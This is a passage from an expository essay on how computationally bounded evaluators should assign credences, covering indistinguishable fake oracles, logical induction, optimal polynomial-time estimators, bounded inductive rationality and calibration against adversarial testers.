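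This is a counterexample to any rule that indistinguishable hypotheses should get equal credence. In both versions of the machine, no feasible test changes the odds, so they stay at 1 to 1 with the coin and 5 to 1 with the die.

A defender can answer that the die gives the evaluator a reason to favour one hypothesis, which premise 3 excludes. The sealed box might still be a case with no such reason, since nobody knows how often aliens sell genuine oracles. But the evaluator has evidence besides the box's answers, including physics. A genuine oracle needs an actual infinity, and laws of nature that allowed one would presumably show up in experiments unrelated to the box. So far, no experiment has needed an infinite quantity to explain it. When a physical theory predicts an infinite density, physicists usually take this as a sign that the theory has broken down. Finney relied on this kind of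 judgement when he doubted that the box was a true oracle.

Some fakes would also require new physics. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang, far fewer than the $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) steps that one such fake takes per answer. An evaluator that distrusts infinities will still prefer this fake to a genuine oracle. One that distrusts arbitrary numbers may prefer the oracle, because the fake stops working at a particular enormous limit, and it is hard to see why the limit would be there rather than elsewhere, whether it is natural or set by the aliens. Neither preference is obviously unreasonable.

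The defender might now widen premise 1 to cover every observation the evaluator can feasibly make, including experiments in physics. The only remaining ground for favouring one hypothesis would be a feeling that it is simpler or less extravagant, and the defender could refuse to count such feelings as reasons. That refusal would undermine ordinary induction, which depends on them. Suppose a pocket calculator has never made a mistake. It may work for ever, or it may start to fail in any one of the next 99 years. No test available today separates these 100 hypotheses. If each gets a credence of 1 per cent, the evaluator must be 99 per cent sure that the calculator will fail within 99 years. People who trust their calculators give more credence to the hypothesis that the calculator will work for ever, which has no special date in it.

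The evaluator has to assign credences to the hypotheses about the calculator today, even though waiting will eventually separate them. If a defender of the rule exempted them for that reason, the exemption would also cover many fake oracles, such as one that will print "does not halt" for a program that stops in 50 years.

### Small differences add up

Requiring equal credence for every two hypotheses that cannot be told apart can force equal credence on hypotheses that are easy to tell apart. If A and B have the same credence, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. But indistinguishability isn't transitive, because many undetectable differences can add up to an obvious one.

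Suppose there are boxes numbered from 0 to $2^{100}$. Whatever the question, box $i$ prints "halts" with probability $i/2^{100}$ and "does not halt" otherwise. One question distinguishes two neighbouring boxes with an advantage of only $2^{-100}$, and $2^{40}$ questions give an advantage of at most $2^{-60}$. The equal-credence rule therefore requires neighbouring boxes to have the same credence, and so box 0, which never prints "halts", must have the same credence as the last box, which always does.

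A single question tells those two apart. For any test $T$, the advantage between the ends of a chain $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_k$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Adv}_T(X_0,X_k) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Adv}_T(X_{i-1},X_i)$$

Here the $2^{100}$ terms of $2^{-100}$ each add up to 1. If the box on the table prints "halts" once, it can't be box 0, so credence in box 0 falls to zero. The rule would then require zero credence in every other box in the row, including the one on the table.

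A chain like this can connect any two devices if each box in it imitates the first device with a certain probability and the second the rest of the time. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore give equal credence to any two hypotheses.

The usual reply is that a chain of $2^{100}$ boxes is too long to matter. If an evaluator can distinguish neighboring boxes with an advantage of at most $2^{-60}$, it can distinguish the ends of a million-link chain with an advantage of at most about $2^{-40}$, which is still undetectable in practice. Under the standard definition, polynomially many negligible advantages add up to a negligible one, and cryptographers routinely use such chains to prove that two sources are indistinguishable. A defender can therefore restrict the rule to a list of hypotheses short enough for the evaluator to store. Equal credence would then be consistent along any chain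 drawn from the list, but it would also depend on what the list contains.

### One oracle and nine fakes

Suppose a box is either a genuine oracle or one of nine fakes of increasing strength, and no efficient test can tell any two of the ten apart. Giving each possibility equal credence puts the genuine oracle at 1/10. But the evaluator could instead group the fakes together and compare two hypotheses, "the box is genuine" and "the box is one of the nine fakes". No efficient test separates these either, so equal credence now puts the genuine oracle at 1/2. The same rule therefore gives two incompatible credences for the same hypothesis, depending on how the fakes are grouped.

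This is an old difficulty with premise 4, traditionally called the principle of indifference. It is worse here because the natural ways of choosing between the two counts don't help. If the evaluator treats the nine fakes as one hypothesis because they behave alike in every test, it must include the genuine oracle too, since the oracle behaves the same way, and then there is nothing to divide credence between. Counting programs and weighting each by its length, as the universal prior does, gives a definite answer for the fakes, but that answer is no longer equal credence, and a genuine oracle has no program to measure.

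The choice still matters after years of testing. Suppose better computers eventually let the testers rule out the eight weakest fakes, leaving the genuine oracle and the strongest fake.

| Starting point | Credence in the genuine oracle at first | After ruling out eight fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credence for all ten boxes | 10% | 50% |
| Equal credence for "genuine" and "fake" | 50% | 90% |

In the second row, the evaluator ends with odds of 9 to 1 between two hypotheses that it can't tell apart. The equal-credence rule would require it to reset the odds to even, although it has received no evidence favoring one over the other. The rule therefore conflicts with Bayes' rule even for an evaluator that followed both from the start.

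The table also supports a better argument for taking genuine oracles seriously. Each fake that the testers rule out leaves more credence for the remaining hypotheses. Someone who keeps insisting that the box is a fake has to believe in a stronger and stronger one, which starts to look stubborn after enough failed attempts to expose it. How quickly credence in a genuine oracle should rise depends on how the evaluator first spread its credence over fakes of different strengths. An evaluator that gave a large share to fakes beyond any feasible test will keep that share no matter how many tests it runs.

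Equal credence is also a problem when the list of hypotheses is infinite. There is a crude fake for every limit $N$, and a tester limited to $t$ steps can't tell apart the infinitely many fakes with $N \ge t$. If each had the same positive credence, however small, the total would exceed 1, and if each had zero credence, the total would normally be zero too.

Bruno de Finetti suggested a solution for such cases. He accepted that the probabilities of finitely many incompatible events must add up, but denied that this has to hold for infinitely many. Every fake could then have a credence of zero while the credence that the box is one of them is 1. Lopez-Wild proves that no computer can use this solution, because in the kinds of spaces that matter here, every probability measure that an algorithm can compute also adds up over infinitely many events. A computable evaluator that covers all the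 fakes must therefore give some more credence than others.

### A buyer's decision

So far, unequal credences have made no difference to what anyone does. They begin to matter when money depends on the answer to a question unlike any the testers could check.

Suppose a company can buy the box for 10 million dollars and use it to answer everyday questions like the ones in the tests. The answers are worth 12 million. A genuine oracle and a good fake would both get these questions right, so the company makes 2 million either way and doesn't need to know which one it bought.

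The company also owns a dam, and wants to know whether the control program could ever open all the gates at once. It can turn this into a question about halting, but the program is far longer than any that the testers could check. The box prints "does not halt", meaning that the gates will never all open. If the box is genuine, the company can safely cancel a backup system and save 60 million dollars. If the box is a fake that prints "does not halt" whenever it finds no proof, the answer is worth little, and the risk of a flood turns the saving into an average loss of 20 million. With a credence of $\pi$ that the box is genuine after this answer, the expected gain from relying on it, in millions, is

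$$60\pi - 20(1-\pi) = 80\pi - 20$$

The company should rely on the answer only if $\pi$ is greater than 1/4.

| Credence that the box is genuine | Everyday questions | Relying on the box for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +2.0 million | +20.0 million |
| 1/10 | +2.0 million | −12.0 million |
| 1/1,001 | +2.0 million | −19.9 million |

The company cancels the backup system if it gives equal credence to "genuine" and "fake". It keeps the backup if it gives equal credence to each of the ten boxes on the list, or if it assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the fake. An equal-credence rule therefore can't guide the company's decision unless it specifies whether the credence should be one half or one tenth.

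A defender could reply that a flood is itself a test. The dam will run the control program for decades, which is more computing time than the testers had, and if the gates open, everybody will know that the box was wrong. On this view, the two hypotheses were never indistinguishable, and the argument for equal credence shouldn't have applied to them. The reply is fair, but it greatly limits where the argument applies. If a buyer could gain or lose by the difference between two hypotheses, some future event must depend on that difference. So if the rule covers only pairs without such an event, the credences it sets never affect a decision.

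The company may be able to avoid the question by shifting the risk to the sellers. Friedman's aliens offered a guarantee with their device. If the sellers of this box agreed to pay for any damage caused by a wrong answer, relying on it would save the company 60 million dollars if the box is genuine and cost nothing if it is fake. Any credence above zero that the box is genuine would then be enough to justify relying on it. But the guarantee would cover only errors that somebody notices, and the company would need some confidence that the aliens will still be around to pay if the dam fails.

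## What rules for credence can an evaluator with limited time follow?

Equal credence gives the dam's owner no usable advice, and Bayes' rule only revises credences the evaluator already has. Researchers have proposed other rules that judge an evaluator by whether any efficient rival could keep winning money from it, forecast better than it does, or predict higher rewards and then obtain them. A computer can satisfy each of these rules, but it often needs more time than the rivals do.

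### Prices on sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method for handling logical uncertainty in which credences are prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 70 per cent is a price of 70 cents. Each day the evaluator posts new prices and has to buy or sell shares at them. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most $n$ characters.

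A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Some shares may never pay out, so the definition of exploitation uses the value of a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that agrees with the published theorems and respects "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the evaluator if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. An evaluator meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

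For example, suppose the evaluator always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and then gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once "A or B" is a theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 in total under every remaining assignment of truth values.

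The evaluator looks for prices at which the traders' orders cancel out. Suppose one trader values a share at 70 cents and another values it at 40 cents. Each buys ten shares for every dollar its valuation is above the price, and sells at the same rate when its valuation is below the price. At 55 cents, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so their orders cancel. If the first trader had twice as much influence, the price would be 60 cents.

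The evaluator combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and posts prices at which the supertrader has practically nothing to gain. Some traders' losses could cancel out another's gains, so the evaluator limits how much each trader can lose, which keeps their total losses finite. If any trader gained without limit, the supertrader would then do so too, which the prices prevent.

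This works only if the orders change continuously with the price. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying when the price is below 50 cents and selling when it isn't. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must make no trade at some price in between.

The same sentence shows why the evaluator needs more time than its traders. If it could compute its prices in polynomial time, a trader could compute them too and write a simple buy or sell order into its strategy for the day. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time, and could limit its risk by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion for any deductive process, but they call their algorithm impractical.

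### Far digits and halting programs

The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could write out its value at (4, 4) in decimal. Let sentence $n$ be the claim that the digit of π at position Ack($n$, $n$) is a 7. Each sentence is easy to write down, but computing the digit takes far longer than $n$ days.

If no efficient trader can pick out a group of these sentences in which the fraction of true sentences differs from one in ten, the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time, pay out $1 for about one share in ten, and gain about $50 on every 1,000 sales. A trader may use the prices to choose its group, so the assumption also means that it can't find a bias by looking only at days when the price is high.

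The same applies to halting questions. Suppose an efficient method generates a list of programs, PA settles whether each one halts, about one in ten does, and the traders find no pattern. The price of "halts" then also approaches 10 cents. If there is a pattern, the evaluator learns it. For example, if the method generates only programs that halt, the price of "program $n$ halts" on day $n$ approaches $1, even if running the program would take vastly longer than computing the price.

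The prices differ later:

| Question | Price while traders find no pattern | Price in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Is this far digit of π a 7? | About 10 cents | 0 or $1, after a computation whose length has a known limit |
| Does this program halt? (PA settles it) | About 10 cents | 0 or $1, but no computable function limits the wait |
| Does this program halt? (PA doesn't settle it) | The theorem doesn't say | Strictly between 0 and $1 |

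An example of the last kind is program $C$, which searches for a contradiction in PA. The evaluator learns that $C$ won't halt within any number of steps it can efficiently describe, but its credence that $C$ halts never falls to zero.

Good credences of this kind can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a far digit of π decides whether a whole group is true or false. An evaluator who can't predict the digits should assign each sentence a credence of 50 per cent. If the group of a million is true, at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far are true. If the next group is false, the figure falls to 10 per cent or less. Anyone who judged the evaluator by this record would think it incompetent, even though no efficient forecaster could have done better.

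### The best efficient forecast

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet about whether the number on a car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Someone who can't factor it mentally can still combine the general frequency of primes with the fact that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, and get a probability of a little over one in five. A direct test would settle this bet in a known amount of time (the number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099). A bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist might never be settled, and Kosoy thinks it is much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability.

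Kosoy's rule applies to a set of questions with a probability distribution over them. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator $P$ that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible as the questions get longer. Other versions of the definition allow a larger gap.

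This rule gives a definite answer for the machine that stretches a seed if a die lands on six and otherwise tosses coins. If the generator is good, the best efficient forecast that a string has a seed is about one in six for every string, with a mean squared error of 0.139. The equal-credence rule ignores how often the machine uses a seed and forecasts one half, which gives an error of 0.25.

Kosoy gives conditions under which optimal estimators are calibrated and obey versions of the usual laws of probability. For example, the estimates for two incompatible answers add up to an estimate for "one or the other". A closely related definition, much like outcome indistinguishability, requires that no efficient test find a correlation with the estimator's errors.

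Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator exists for any set of questions if the estimator can use short advice for each question length. The advice is the text of the best short program. A best efficient forecast therefore exists for halting questions, but there may be no known way to find it.

The evaluator can find it if it can efficiently generate typical questions together with answers that are right on average. For the die machine, it can do this by running its own copy. It then tries every program of up to $l$ bits on $l^4$ sample questions and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. This takes polynomial time because $l$ grows only logarithmically, but the search is slow even for small $l$. With $l = 20$, there are about two million programs and 160,000 samples, so at 1,000 steps per run and a billion steps a second, the search takes about four days. Few interesting programs fit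 into 20 bits, but with $l = 40$ the search takes about 178,000 years.

A sealed box could supply sample answers to halting questions, but Dai's box would take 18 years to answer 160,000 of them. The evaluator would also learn to predict the box's answers, whether or not they were right.

### Hypotheses that make promises

The dam's owner needs credences only as a means to a good decision. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a rule for choices directly. In each of a series of decisions, an agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for it.

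The rule has two parts:

- The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short, in total, of what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and the value of a far binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment, with a promised reward of 0.6. That reward is always paid, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually stay at 0.6 or above, and since it may not overestimate, it must earn 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by almost always taking the sure payment.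 If the sure payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the digit, with a promised reward just under 0.5, would lead the agent to choose the digit.

The agent can test the hypothesis "Rely on the box and expect 0.9" whatever is inside the box, so it never needs a credence that the box is a genuine oracle.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by having hypotheses compete in an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action, and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 but earns 0.5 on average loses 0.4 per test, so a starting balance of 10 lasts for about 25 tests. Small allowances later give it further chances. These shrink over time, but the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit.

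If the hypotheses take time proportional to $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent needs only $g(t)$ multiplied by a function that can grow as slowly as we like. Except in trivial cases, time proportional to $g(t)$ is not enough.

The rule also covers a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve consistently. In the adversarial offer, the first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance, and the best choice would always contradict that knowledge. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, which is better than 0.5. If it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, and the first would be better.

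An agent that follows the auction rule avoids this problem. The hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5 is always accurate. Whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 1, the agent receives nothing. It therefore learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. Oesterheld and colleagues count only the rewards the agent receives, because an agent judged by what the other option would have paid could never do well here without choosing randomly.

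| Rule | Rivals | Main guarantee | Time the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Traders that run in polynomial time | No trader gains without limit at limited risk | More than any polynomial |
| Optimal estimators | Forecasters that run in polynomial time | No forecaster has a noticeably lower squared error | Polynomial, given sample questions with answers |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Hypotheses that run in time $g(t)$ | Average reward at least matches what a reliable hypothesis promises | Slightly more than $g(t)$ |

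### A speaker with more computing power

None of these guarantees covers rivals with much more time than the evaluator. Abram Demski's work on filtered evidence considers a listener who learns from a speaker who chooses which facts to report. To account for this choice, the listener needs credences about what the speaker will say as well as about what is true. Demski found that a listener with computable credences rules out both the hypothesis that the speaker recites a halting oracle and the hypothesis that the speaker has slightly more computing power than the listener.

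A simplified version in which the speaker only says yes or no shows how this can happen. Suppose the listener gives positive probability to one endless series of answers. That probability can't exceed the product of the probabilities the listener forecasts for each answer as it hears the series, so those forecasts must approach 1. From some point on, the listener always gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A program could then produce the rest of the series by following the listener's forecasts, so the series is computable. The halting oracle's answers are not computable, so the listener gives them zero probability.

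The second exclusion follows from Putnam's construction, because a speaker with slightly more time than the listener can always give whichever answer the listener thinks less likely. This doesn't exclude every more powerful speaker, since one that uses a supercomputer to say "yes" every time is easy to predict. With more time, the listener could add any particular computable series to its prior, but no amount of time would let it add the oracle.

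### Easy for an ideal learner, hard for a computer

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, the philosopher Gordon Belot examines a problem that looks much simpler. A learner sees the bits of a sequence one at a time and tries to predict the next, knowing that some program generates the sequence. Without limits on computation, the learner could list all computable sequences and always predict with the first one that fits the data, and it would eventually stop making mistakes. A Bayesian who gave each computable sequence a positive prior would also succeed, and would become almost certain of each prediction.

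A computer can't make that list, because no program can pick out exactly the programs that never get stuck. Belot uses "self-describing" sequences to show how this limits learners that work through a list. Each sequence starts with $k$ zeros and a 1, and program number $k$ generates the whole sequence. A simple learner can predict zeros until the first 1 appears, then count the zeros and run program $k$ from then on, making only one mistake. But no computable learner that works through a list can learn all the self-describing sequences.

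A computable Bayesian can make as few mistakes as the simple learner, but only by keeping its credences close to 50 per cent. Belot's construction runs the simple learner in the background. If the learner takes $m$ steps to predict a bit, the Bayesian's credence in that bit is $1/2 + 10^{-(m+1)}$, so after 100 steps it exceeds 1/2 by only $10^{-101}$. The Bayesian's logarithmic loss is therefore practically the same as that of a forecaster that assigns 1/2 to every bit.

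Belot proves that no prior avoids this entirely. For any margin, however small, there is some self-describing sequence on which the Bayesian's credence returns to within that margin of one half infinitely often. Although the Bayesian knows that the sequence is computable, its prior must also give some credence to the uncomputable sequences as a group, even though each one gets zero. It needs this credence to help it learn computable sequences, not because it thinks the world might be uncomputable.

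### Which laws of probability can a computer obey?

The usual laws become harder to satisfy when credences cover all the sentences of arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) first consider priors that give every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, because it could then be used to define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Arithmetic can define anything a program computes, so no program can compute such a prior.

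A weaker requirement is certainty only about what the axioms prove. Some priors that meet it are definable in arithmetic, but none is computable. Such a prior gives provable sentences probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, so a program that computed it would separate the two. No program can do this, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. An evaluator with a computer is therefore never fully coherent about arithmetic on any particular day. Logical induction's prices become coherent only in the limit, and no program can compute that limit.

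If PA is consistent, the price of "$C$ halts within $n$ steps" goes to zero for any number $n$, but the price of "$C$ halts" stays above zero in the limit. The difference is credence in the non-standard models from Kosoy's deceptive box example. An evaluator that counted only the cases where $C$ halts within some ordinary number of steps would have to give "$C$ halts" zero credence. To treat every program this way, it would have to solve the halting problem.

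This is consistent with Lopez-Wild's theorem that computable probability measures must add up over infinitely many events, because the non-standard cases make up the rest of the total. De Finetti's proposal assigns zero credence to each fake oracle's limit and 1 to all of them together, with no other cases to make up the difference.

No program can calculate credences like these for every set of limits by looking up which numbers belong to the set. Given the set of all numbers, such a program would have to print something close to 1 after finitely many lookups. Let $K$ be the largest number it looks up. Given only the numbers up to $K$, the program would get the same replies and print the same answer, but the credence in a finite set of limits should be zero.

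Lopez-Wild concludes that bounded agents' credences should add up over infinitely many events. By the same standard, evaluators need not be fully coherent about arithmetic.

### What do these rules say about today?

An evaluator could post absurd prices for a billion days and still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because no trader can gain more than a finite amount in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm converges slowly. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still states the criterion in terms of unlimited profit. A guarantee about the distant future doesn't help someone who has to decide about the dam this week.

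Oesterheld and colleagues reply that we can't expect a theory to give the right odds on Goldbach's conjecture or the best use of ten hours on a particular computer. A theory can require only that an agent learn from repeated problems, so an agent that starts with other odds on the binary digits of π isn't irrational if it learns to bet at even odds. I find this convincing for digits of π, where the agent gets plenty of practice. It helps less with the dam, because the company owns only one. The company has to decide which earlier questions resemble this one, and the box may have been right about all the short programs and wrong about most of the long ones.

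Some guarantees apply after a finite time. In the auction, no hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance. Suppose the allowance in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, divided among the hypotheses in fixed shares. Over 10,000 rounds, the allowances add up to about 200, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most 0.02 per round on average.

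We can also work out how long a good hypothesis has to wait. One that always keeps its promises loses nothing when the agent tests it. Once its allowance adds up to 1, it can afford any bid, and from then on the agent's estimate never falls below what it promises. The wait depends on its share:

| Share of the allowance | Rounds until it can afford any bid | Time at one round an hour |
|---|---|---|
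| 1 in 1,000 | 250,000 | 29 years |
| 1 in a million | 250 billion | 29 million years |

The shares therefore act much like a prior. An evaluator that gives "rely on the box" a large share will start relying on the box within a few years, while one that gives it a tiny share may never do so in practice. Any fixed positive shares satisfy the rule, so the evaluator must still choose them on other grounds.

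## How can a tester exploit an evaluator's limits?

The rules in the last section protect an evaluator against rivals who have limited time and must work everything out themselves. They give less protection against a tester who controls the events or starts with a secret that the evaluator would need centuries to uncover, and such a tester can win with an ordinary laptop.

### An event that depends on the forecast

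Suppose an evaluator forecasts every morning how likely a lamp is to come on that day. The tester controls the switch and turns the lamp on exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. The resulting sequence works like Putnam's contrary sequence, but its target is the evaluator's calibration. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, trace this kind of sequence to a 1985 article by the statistician Philip Dawid.

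A simple evaluator might use Laplace's rule, which forecasts $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ events in $n$ days. The first five days go as follows:

| Day | Times the lamp has come on | Forecast | Does the lamp come on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 50% | No |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 33% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 50% | No |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 40% | Yes |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | No |

The lamp comes on whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and stays off otherwise. Any method that announces one definite number a day is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points every day, however much computing time it uses.

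A check that groups nearby forecasts together would miss this. By day 1,000 the forecast under Laplace's rule is 49.95 per cent, and the lamp comes on every other day. Someone who put forecasts of 49.95 and 50 per cent into the same group would find the record excellent. Kusum's predictor stays calibrated on its own contrary sequence in this sense. But such grouping hides nothing if the evaluator may announce only multiples of 10 per cent. The usual calibration score is the squared gap between each forecast and how often the lamp came on when that forecast was given, averaged over all days. On Dawid's sequence this score never falls below 1/4.

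### Forecasts drawn at random

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that an evaluator can escape by drawing its forecasts at random. Hu and Shmaya give a small example with only two forecasts, 25 and 75 per cent. The evaluator keeps two counts:

- $a$ is the number of times the lamp stayed off after a forecast of 75 per cent, minus the number of times it came on.
- $b$ is the number of times the lamp came on after a forecast of 25 per cent, minus the number of times it stayed off.

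If both counts are positive, the evaluator announces 25 per cent with probability $a/(a+b)$ and 75 per cent otherwise. If not, it announces a forecast whose count isn't positive.

Suppose $a$ is 6 and $b$ is 2, so the evaluator announces 25 per cent with probability 3/4. If the tester leaves the lamp off, $a$ rises by 1 with probability 1/4 and $b$ falls by 1 with probability 3/4. These changes cancel on average when weighted by the counts, since $6 \times 1/4 = 2 \times 3/4$, and they also cancel if the tester turns the lamp on. So if we treat a negative count as zero, $a^2+b^2$ grows by at most 1 a day on average, whatever the tester does. After 10,000 days the counts are typically no more than about 100, or 1 per cent of the days.

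This only ensures that the lamp comes on at least about half the time after the higher forecast and at most about half the time after the lower one. With a finer set of forecasts, the evaluator can push the whole calibration score as close to zero as it likes. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) proves this by treating forecasting as a game. If the tester had to announce the probabilities they would use to set the lamp, the evaluator could repeat them, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast, and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem for games between two opponents then implies that the evaluator has a random strategy that works without the announcement.

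The tester may know the evaluator's method and every past forecast and outcome, but must not see the day's draw before setting the lamp. In the example, the tester can know that the odds are three to one in favour of drawing 25 per cent. A tester who also saw which number came up could make the forecast wrong every time.

An evaluator without true randomness could use a good pseudorandom generator with a secret seed. Suppose an efficient tester could spoil this evaluator's calibration but not that of an evaluator using truly random bits. Running the tester against the evaluator would then be an efficient way to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which is impossible if the generator is good. The seed has to stay secret because a tester who learned it could predict every draw.

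A tester can also check calibration against patterns over time. Foster and Vohra describe a series that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. A constant forecast of 50 per cent is right on average overall, on even days and on odd days, but a 1 follows every pair of zeros, so the forecast is miscalibrated on those days. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later proved that, for any countable list of rules for picking out days, some random forecasting scheme is calibrated on the days each rule picks out. The list can include every rule a computer can follow.

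This protects the evaluator's money against a gambler who follows one of those rules. If an event happens on 30 per cent of the days when its price is 30 cents, buying or selling on those days gains nothing on average. A gambler who uses private information to pick the days is a much greater threat to the evaluator's money.

### Bets on a secret factor

Suppose the tester picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and publishes the product. A ticket pays \$1 if the second-lowest binary digit of the smaller factor is 1. For example, the ticket for 77 pays, because the smaller factor is 7, which is 111 in binary. The ticket for 65 doesn't, because the smaller factor is 5, or 101. (The lowest digit would make a poor bet, since every large prime is odd.)

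Suppose also that no efficient method predicts this digit appreciably better than chance. This is a stronger assumption than the hardness of factoring, because an efficient method might reveal one digit without revealing the others. The evaluator then does best to give every ticket a credence of one half. Dwork and colleagues note that in cases like this, no efficient observer would notice if coin tosses replaced the true answers.

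The tester now makes 1,000 of these products and sells tickets at 49 cents each. The evaluator expects to gain a cent on each ticket, but the tester knows all the factors and offers only the tickets that won't pay.

| Tickets | Number | Cost to the evaluator | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the tester offered them all | 1,000 | \$490 | about \$500 | about +\$10 |
| Those the tester does offer | about 500 | \$245 | \$0 | −\$245 |

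The credence of one half is calibrated over the 1,000 numbers, but it is wrong about every ticket the evaluator buys. If the tickets were a thousand times larger, the evaluator would lose \$245,000.

The tester doesn't need a better computer than the evaluator's. A tester can quickly find two 1,024-bit primes and multiply them, but recovering the primes from their product would take very roughly $2^{112}$ steps with the best known methods. The logical induction criterion doesn't protect the evaluator from this tester, because it covers only traders who must compute their orders in polynomial time, and such a trader would have to factor the number.

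### Defences and their costs

One defence is to treat the offer as evidence. If the evaluator assigns probability $\pi$ to the seller knowing the factors and offering only losing tickets, a ticket is worth $(1-\pi)/2$ dollars. At $\pi = 2$ per cent this equals the 49-cent price, so the evaluator should refuse if $\pi$ is any higher.

Even a trusting evaluator can learn to stop buying. A dishonest seller's tickets always lose and an honest seller's lose half the time, so each loss doubles the odds that the seller is dishonest. An evaluator that initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of dishonesty will buy five tickets, lose \$2.45, and stop. The tester can prevent this by revealing the factors only after selling all the tickets, or by including some winners. If 48 per cent of the tickets pay, the tester still makes an average of a cent on each, and 480 winners out of 1,000 would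 not be unusual for an honest seller.

The suspicion also leads the evaluator to turn away honest sellers along with dishonest ones. It requires credences about what the tester knows and wants, which may be harder to form than credences about the digits.

The evaluator could instead widen the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 customers know the factors and the other 900 trade for reasons unrelated to the digit. If the evaluator sells at 55 cents and buys at 45, it loses 45 cents to each informed customer and gains an average of 5 cents from each of the others. It breaks even, because it loses \$45 to the first group and gains \$45 from the second.

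The uninformed customers pay for this protection, and some will leave. Their leaving raises the share of informed customers, which forces the evaluator to widen the gap again. Against a single tester who knows every factor, the evaluator is safe only if it buys at \$0 and sells at \$1, which amounts to not trading.

Declining to bet avoids any loss here, but the evaluator also gives up bets it would have won. And some decisions can't be avoided. The company with the dam must either keep its backup system or cancel it, and each choice is a bet on what the control program will do. If an enemy wrote that program, the company should worry about how the enemy chose it, just as the evaluator should worry about which tickets are on sale.

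Outcome indistinguishability can account for the offer if the offer is treated as part of the case. A test given only the number finds nothing wrong with a forecast of one half, but a test that is also given whether the ticket is on sale can detect the error from a few samples, without factoring.

### Can a test expose a forecaster who knows nothing?

Testers also have to worry about deception, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather may still want to pass as an expert. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example of a test that compares the average forecast of rain with the share of days on which it rained.

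A forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can add up its forecasts so far and compare the total with the number of rainy days. If the totals agree, it announces 50 per cent. If its total is too low, it announces 100 per cent, and if its total is too high, it announces 0 per cent. The totals never differ by more than one half, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share of rainy days.

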